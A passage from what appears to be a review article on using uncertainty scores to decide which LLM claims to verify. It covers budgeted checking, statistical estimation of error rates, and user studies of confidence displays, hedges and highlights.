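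Dividing uncertainty by cost can also cause problems. Yang (2026), in *Heteroskedastic Signals in Budgeted LLM Verification*, ranked computer programs and mathematics answers by uncertainty divided by the cost of a check. Of the most expensive quarter of Qwen3-8B's programs, 71% were wrong, but the uncertainty score was almost useless within that group and the ranking sent only 15% of it for checking. Yang then gave each of four cost groups its own cut-off. At a 20% budget, this raised the share of checked programs that were wrong from 61% to 66% for Qwen3-8B, and from 69% to 84% for LLaMA3-8B. But on Qwen3-8B's mathematics answers, the share fell from 38% to 31%, so separate cut-offs need testing too.

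### A few errors in a long document

The knowledge graph and the planted errors both give the reviewer many mistakes to find, but a good summary or report might contain dozens of true claims and only one or two false ones. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) models what a reader can conclude when someone checks part of such a document and finds nothing wrong.

In the model, a document either has no false claims or has a fixed number of them, f. The reviewer picks b of the document's n claims at random and never misjudges one. The document passes if all b are true. A document with f false claims passes with this probability:

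q = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)

C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b claims from n. If p is the probability that the document was free of errors before the check, the probability after a pass is:

reliability = p / [p + (1 − p) × q]

Bańka and Chudziak assume a 50% chance that a document contains errors (p = 0.5) and two false claims if it does (f = 2). With 10 claims and 5 checks, the reviewer misses both false claims 22% of the time, so a document that passes has an 82% chance of having no errors. With 80 claims and the same 5 checks, the reviewer misses both 88% of the time, so more documents pass, but one that passes has only a 53% chance of having no errors.

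To reach 80% reliability, the reviewer has to check 5 of 10 claims or 40 of 80. To reach 90%, the reviewer has to check 7 of 10 or 53 of 80. If the number of errors stays at two, the reviewer has to check roughly the same share of the document however long it is. Reliability also depends heavily on the starting probability. If 90% of documents have no errors before any checks, 5 random checks of 80 claims raise reliability only to 91%.

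Bańka and Chudziak leave ranked checking to future work, but it is easy to add to the model. Let t be the chance that a false claim is among those the reviewer checks. If the two false claims are independent, the chance of missing both is (1 − t)². For 80% reliability, this chance must be no more than 0.25, so t must be at least a half. With random checks, t is the share of claims checked, so the reviewer must check half of the document.

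Using an uncertainty score to choose claims can reach the same t with far fewer checks than choosing them at random. In *MUCH*, claim-conditioned probability flagged 48% of false claims and 10% of true ones. At those rates, a reviewer would check about nine claims in a document with 78 true claims and two false ones. The chance of missing both errors would be 0.52², or 0.27, and a pass would mean 79% reliability. A reviewer choosing claims at random would have to check 38 to reach the same reliability.

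This estimate is optimistic if the two errors have the same cause, such as one misunderstanding that affects two sentences. If the score always flags both or neither, nine checks give 66% reliability. If the model is so confident in both false claims that the score ranks them no higher than true ones, nine checks give only 56%. In all three cases the reviewer finds no errors in nine checks, and so can't tell from that document which figure applies.

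### Random checks alongside ranked ones

Ranking answers by uncertainty can find fewer confident errors than random checking. In tests on financial questions, Wang counted an answer as confident if all eight resampled answers agreed with it. With a 20% budget, random checking would find about 20% of the confident errors. Ranking by P(True) found 23% for Qwen3-8B, 22% for Gemma-2-9B and only 7% for Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier that combined P(True) with token probabilities found 25%, 22% and 11%, respectively. Llama's uncertain answers filled most of the queue, which left few checks for its confident errors. Probes found 26% to 40%.

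Random checks are not a quick way to find these errors, since most of them will land on true claims. Their main use is to measure how many errors the ranking leaves behind. Consider the earlier example of 1,000 claims with 100 false ones, in which the 160 most uncertain claims contain 64 errors and the other 840 contain 36. Suppose the reviewer checks those 160 and a random 40 of the rest, and finds 64 errors in the first group and 2 in the second. Each of the 40 random claims stands for 21 unchecked or checked claims in its group, because 840/40 = 21. The estimated total is:

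64 + 2 × 21 = 106 errors

This is close to the true figure of 100. If the reviewer had combined the two groups, they would have estimated from the 66 errors in 200 checks that 33% of all the claims, or 330, were false.

A similar distortion can affect tests of automatic raters. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), a language model that looked for unsupported statements had, with neutral prompts, a precision of 67% on a set of difficult cases and 96% in a representative sample. The samples were small, but a team that tested the rater only on difficult cases could easily have rejected it for everyday use.

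The reviewer doesn't have to divide the claims into two groups. *Active Statistical Inference*, by Zrnic and Candès (2024), gives every item some chance of a check and a higher chance to uncertain ones. To estimate an error rate, the method starts from a predicted chance of error for each claim and corrects it with the results of the checks:

estimated error rate = average of [fᵢ + (yᵢ − fᵢ) × checkedᵢ / πᵢ]

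Here fᵢ is the predicted chance that claim i is false, and yᵢ is 1 if it is false and 0 if it is true. The indicator checkedᵢ is 1 if the reviewer checks the claim and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the probability of checking it. Dividing by πᵢ corrects for some claims being less likely to be checked than others. The estimate is right on average even if the predictions are poor, and good predictions make it more precise.

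However, very small checking probabilities can make the estimate unstable. If a confident claim had a 1 in 500 chance of being checked and the check finds it false, it counts as nearly 500 errors. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) shows this with survey data on a presidential candidate's approval. When the model's uncertainty estimates were poor, choosing people by uncertainty gave a less precise result than choosing them at random.

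Their solution is to mix the two sets of probabilities:

new πᵢ = (1 − ρ) × uncertainty-based πᵢ + ρ × overall share checked

ρ ranges from 0, where claims are chosen by uncertainty alone, to 1, where they are chosen at random. If ρ is 0.2 and the reviewer can check 20% of the claims, every claim has at least a 4% chance of being checked, so no error can count as more than 25 errors. The method estimates the best ρ from the data and allows for mistakes in that estimate. In the survey example, the mixture gave more precise results than either uncertainty or random selection alone.

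Random checks can also keep a cut-off up to date. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two cut-offs. It accepts answers with high confidence, rejects those with low confidence and sends the rest to a person or another reliable checker. It also sends the checker a small random share of the accepted and rejected answers, and uses the results to adjust the cut-offs so that the rates of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections stay close to chosen limits. Without these random checks, the system couldn't detect that it was accepting wrong answers, even if a change in the model or the questions had made the cut-offs useless.

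The number of random checks a team needs depends on how low an error rate it has to demonstrate. If n random checks find no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Forty clean checks show only that fewer than about 7% of the confident claims are false. To show that fewer than 1% are false, the team would need about 300 clean checks. That is too many for a single document, but a team that reviews 20 documents a week could reach 300 in five weeks by checking three random claims per document, provided the model and the type of document stay the same.

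## What people do when they are shown uncertainty

Unlike a reviewer with a ranked list of what to check, most people who use a language model read an answer and decide for themselves whether to look anything up. An uncertainty score helps them only if it improves that decision.

### When people check without a score

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people online, nearly all in Germany or Switzerland. Of the 187 who used language models, 38% said they always verified the output, 51% selectively and 11% never. These answers may overstate how often people verify, since some who claimed to verify everything also admitted to trusting the model's summaries uncritically. The paper cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on a model's output without checking it.

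Many of the selective checkers decided what to verify based on how serious a mistake would be, so they checked facts for a university essay but not for casual questions. Others checked when an answer looked odd. One participant did so only "if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me", a rule that misses any hallucination that reads well. Several participants asked for a confidence score to help them.

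### Scores for answers, reasoning steps and words

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether such scores change what people do, and whether it matters how small a part of the answer each score covers. They recruited 192 people in the United States, nearly all with university degrees and none with medical jobs. Each person answered eight yes/no medical questions, such as whether spironolactone is an approved treatment for acne. Each question came with a prepared answer from GPT-4o-mini and a list of sources. Four of the prepared answers were wrong. Participants could open the sources or search the web before answering.

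Everyone read the same text. One group of 48 saw no scores, and three other groups of 48 each saw one of these displays:

| Level | How the researchers got the score | What participants saw |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | The model stated its uncertainty from 0 to 100% | A bar with the uncertain share in red |
| Reasoning step | The model stated its uncertainty about the main claim and each argument for or against it, and a further calculation adjusted the figures | A diagram linking the main claim to the arguments, with a score for each |
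| Word | One minus the probability of the word | Red shading behind the words, darker for higher uncertainty |

For a word made of several tokens, the researchers averaged the log probabilities:

uncertainty(word) = 1 − exp(average log probability of its tokens)

If a word has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its uncertainty is about 0.29. Participants could point at a word to see its exact score, and could hide the shading on words that scored below a level they chose.

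The three displays differ in their level of detail and in how the scores were calculated and drawn. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this as realistic, because each level of detail normally needs its own method. But it also means the experiment compares three complete designs and can't isolate the effect of detail.

| Result | No scores | Whole answer | Steps | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 0.674 | 0.657 | 0.669 | 0.730 |
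| Agreed when the model was right | 0.827 | 0.766 | 0.820 | 0.886 |
| Agreed when the model was wrong | 0.517 | 0.551 | 0.519 | 0.573 |
| Gave the right answer | 0.657 | 0.617 | 0.646 | 0.648 |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

Word-level shading was the only display that significantly raised agreement with the model. The step-level diagram left agreement unchanged but reduced checking, with link clicking falling from 0.557 to 0.318 and web searching from 0.342 to 0.247. (The paper treats these figures as shares of questions, but they may be average numbers of clicks, because one confidence interval for link clicks extends above 100%.) The step-level and whole-answer scores made people less confident in their own answers. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, though it was highest in the group with no scores.

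Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word-level shading gives readers "local reassurance", which makes them accept more answers. They think people used the step-level diagram instead of checking elsewhere. One participant in that group skipped verification because the tool seemed to summarize all the key information. A further analysis in the paper suggests that the diagram also raised people's confidence in the model. This is doubtful, because the main analysis found no significant difference in confidence between the groups, and average confidence was lowest in the diagram group.

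### Why accuracy did not improve

The paper offers two explanations for the accuracy result: the model's scores may have been overconfident, and the questions were hard. The displays themselves could also explain it, and the best explanation seems to differ from one display to another.

Because half of the model's answers were wrong, a group's accuracy depends only on how much more often it agreed with right answers than with wrong ones:

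accuracy = ½ + ½ × (agreement when right − agreement when wrong)

Word-level shading raised agreement with both right and wrong answers by about 0.06, so accuracy hardly changed. People accepted more answers without getting better at telling which were right. With a model that is right 90% of the time, the same behaviour would raise accuracy from 0.79 to 0.84, but only because most of the additional answers people accepted would be right. Accepting every answer would give an accuracy of 0.90.

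Poor scores are a plausible explanation here, because token probabilities also depend on wording, but a much weaker one for the whole-answer display. The model's stated uncertainty was 87%, 75%, 55% and 42% for its four wrong answers, and 52%, 21% and 7% for three of its four right ones. If each of these wrong answers is paired with each of the right ones, the wrong answer has the higher score in 11 of the 12 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.92. Even if the fourth right answer had the highest score of all, the AUROC would be 0.69. Eight answers are too few to judge stated uncertainty in general, but they are the ones that participants saw.

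Someone with no medical knowledge who took the scores literally and rejected every answer with a score above 50% would have been right on five of those seven questions, or 71%. The people who saw the scores were right 62% of the time across all eight questions. They were also slightly worse than the group with no scores at telling right answers from wrong ones, though that difference may be due to chance.

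The whole-answer scores seem to have directed some checking to wrong answers. People in that group reported doing their own web searches for 51% of the questions the model got wrong and 40% of those it got right. But they still agreed with 55% of the wrong answers, so many of their checks must have failed or stopped too early. Hard questions and broken or irrelevant links probably contributed.

Difficulty is only part of the explanation. The model's answer included the false claim that spironolactone was approved for acne, but one of the sources it listed was titled "Off-label use of spironolactone in acne". A reader who knew that "off-label" means the regulator has not approved a drug for that use could have caught the error without opening a link.

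For the step-level scores, the display is the most likely explanation, because people checked less when they had the diagram. Their accuracy was almost the same as without scores, so checking less did little harm in this experiment. It could do more harm in a task where checks usually succeed.

The experiment could also have missed a modest benefit. Its planned size was enough to detect a doubling of the odds of a right answer, which would have raised accuracy from 66% to about 79%.

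### Earlier experiments in which cues helped

Three older experiments found clearer benefits. They used now-obsolete models or a made-up system, but they help show when a cue is useful.

In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues asked people to decide which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. In their first experiment, they chose one question because the model tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of down. On that question, people using an ordinary search engine picked the right car 93% of the time, and people using the model did so 47% of the time. Nobody who received a wrong figure asked about it again.

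In the second experiment, the researchers coloured the figures in the model's answers. A figure was red if its token probability was 50% or less and, for one group, green if it was higher. They divided 120 people into three groups, and the table shows their results on the misleading question.

| Highlighting | Chose the right car | Average number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 2.2 |
| Red only | 53% | 3.0 |
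| Red and green | 58% | 3.6 |

On the two routine questions, accuracy was high in every group. The highlights helped on the third because they marked the number that mattered and because checking it was easy. The researchers gave the model the correct measurements after the first query, so asking again would usually produce the right answer. Even so, of the 31 people with highlights who put the whole comparison into their first query, only 15 asked a meaningful follow-up question, compared with 2 of 19 without highlights.

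Highlights are much less useful when they are in the wrong place. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested 30 professional programmers on three short tasks, each with flawed code written by a model. Every programmer did one task without highlights, one with low-probability tokens highlighted, and one with highlights on the tokens a programmer was most likely to edit.

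To find the likely edits, the researchers had six other programmers correct each piece of code, then highlighted the tokens that at least four of the programmers changed. They set the probability cut-off so that both methods highlighted about the same amount of code.

| Result | No highlights | Low probability | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, with a limit of 10 minutes | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
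| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |

Programmers finished significantly faster when the code they were likely to edit was highlighted than when low-probability tokens were. With the likely edits highlighted, they also added less code than they did with no highlights. The differences in tests passed were not statistically significant.

In one task, the only fault the tests could detect was an extra "0". The edit-based method highlighted just that character, while the probability-based method marked ordinary words such as "if" and "return". But the edit-based highlights were based on edits by people who had already repaired the same code, so they show how useful nearly ideal highlights could be. A working product would have to predict edits to code nobody has corrected yet.

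Hedges in the text are a third kind of cue. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with or without help from a fictional search engine. Some of its answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but…", and others with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but…". Villavicencio and colleagues later modeled their own experiment on this one.

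First-person hedges made people agree with the system less often and answer more questions correctly. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. Kim and colleagues added hedges at random to both right and wrong answers, so the hedges did not help by showing which answers were wrong. An exploratory analysis suggests that the hedges made people less willing to accept wrong answers, though people still accepted some.

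Small changes in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% when it began "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% when it began "I am certain it's". "Pretty sure" and "fairly sure" mean much the same. However, all the percentages are multiples of four, so there were probably only about 25 judgements per phrase, and the smaller gaps may be noise.

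Confident wording is a problem when the model uses it for wrong answers. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) estimates the danger as a product:

overreliance risk = how often people rely on confident wording × how often the model is overconfident

People relied on confidently worded answers about 65% of the time. The estimated risk was nearly 10% for GPT-4o and 40% for Llama 3.1 8B. Both estimates use the same reliance rate, so the difference comes from how often each model was confidently wrong.

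### Putting the evidence beside the score

A warning may prompt a reader to check an answer, but the reader still has to find evidence. *U-Lens* (2026) argues that cues in long answers help people notice uncertainty but leave them to decide which uncertain parts matter and what to do about them.

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, tried to make checking easier. They asked 208 online workers to judge an automatic fact-checker's verdicts on eight claims. Participants could accept each verdict or say that it needed more research. Everyone saw the model's certainty as a percentage and could open two evidence documents in the same window. Some also saw a written explanation of the verdict or of the model's uncertainty.

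Participants rated the evidence as the most useful information, regardless of whether the model was certain or its verdict was correct. They used it less often when they also had a written explanation, much as people with the step-level diagram clicked fewer links. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people opened sources only 22% to 28% of the time when they had to follow a link. Showing the evidence on the same page may therefore encourage checking, but their experiment did not compare this with links. It also had no group without a certainty percentage, so we can't tell what the percentage added.

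Professionals can misjudge evidence too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 736 case questions in total, first unaided and then with a language model that cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones by nearly five to one, so roughly 110 wrong answers became right and just over 20 right ones became wrong. How well the physicians relied on the model varied with whether they judged that its sources supported the answer. The study tested citations, not uncertainty scores, but it gives a reason to doubt the assumption in many simulations of checking that reviewers make no mistakes.

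### When unmarked text looks safe

Highlighting some words may lead readers to trust the rest. Several programmers whom Vasconcelos and colleagues interviewed took a lack of highlights as a sign that the code was correct. One said of unmarked code, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine". Others pointed out that highlights can't mark missing code, such as a case the program fails to handle.

The task with the extra "0" had a fault of this kind. Deleting the "0" made the code pass the tests, but the code still failed in one case the tests did not cover. Three of the nine programmers who saw the edit-based highlights submitted it in that state, compared with two of the eleven who saw no highlights. These numbers are too small to show that the highlights caused the mistake.

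Another result looks like stronger evidence but probably isn't. With the edit-based highlights, programmers kept 87.1% of the unmarked tokens, while those without highlights kept 79.3% of all tokens. But the second figure includes the tokens that the edit-based method would have marked, and programmers often changed those even without a highlight, keeping only 53.5% of them. The paper's averages imply that these tokens made up about 23% of the code. Without them, the rate for the group with no highlights is:

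(0.793 − 0.23 × 0.535) / 0.77 ≈ 0.87

Programmers therefore kept the unmarked code about equally often with and without highlights. Some said in interviews that they trusted it more with the highlights, but their edits showed little sign of this.

The danger would be greater with errors that the model makes confidently, because they would usually be unmarked. The total share of errors that a reader catches is:

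share caught = s × m + (1 − s) × u

Here s is the share of errors that the highlights mark, m is the share of marked errors that the reader catches, and u is the share of unmarked errors that the reader catches. For example, a reader might catch 30% of errors without highlights, but 80% of marked errors and 10% of unmarked ones with them. If the highlights mark 48% of the errors, as claim-conditioned probability did in *MUCH* at the cut-off used earlier, the reader catches about 44% of all errors. If they mark only 20%, the reader catches 24%, which is fewer than without highlights. A team can estimate u for its own readers by planting errors in unmarked passages and comparing how many people find them with and without the highlights.
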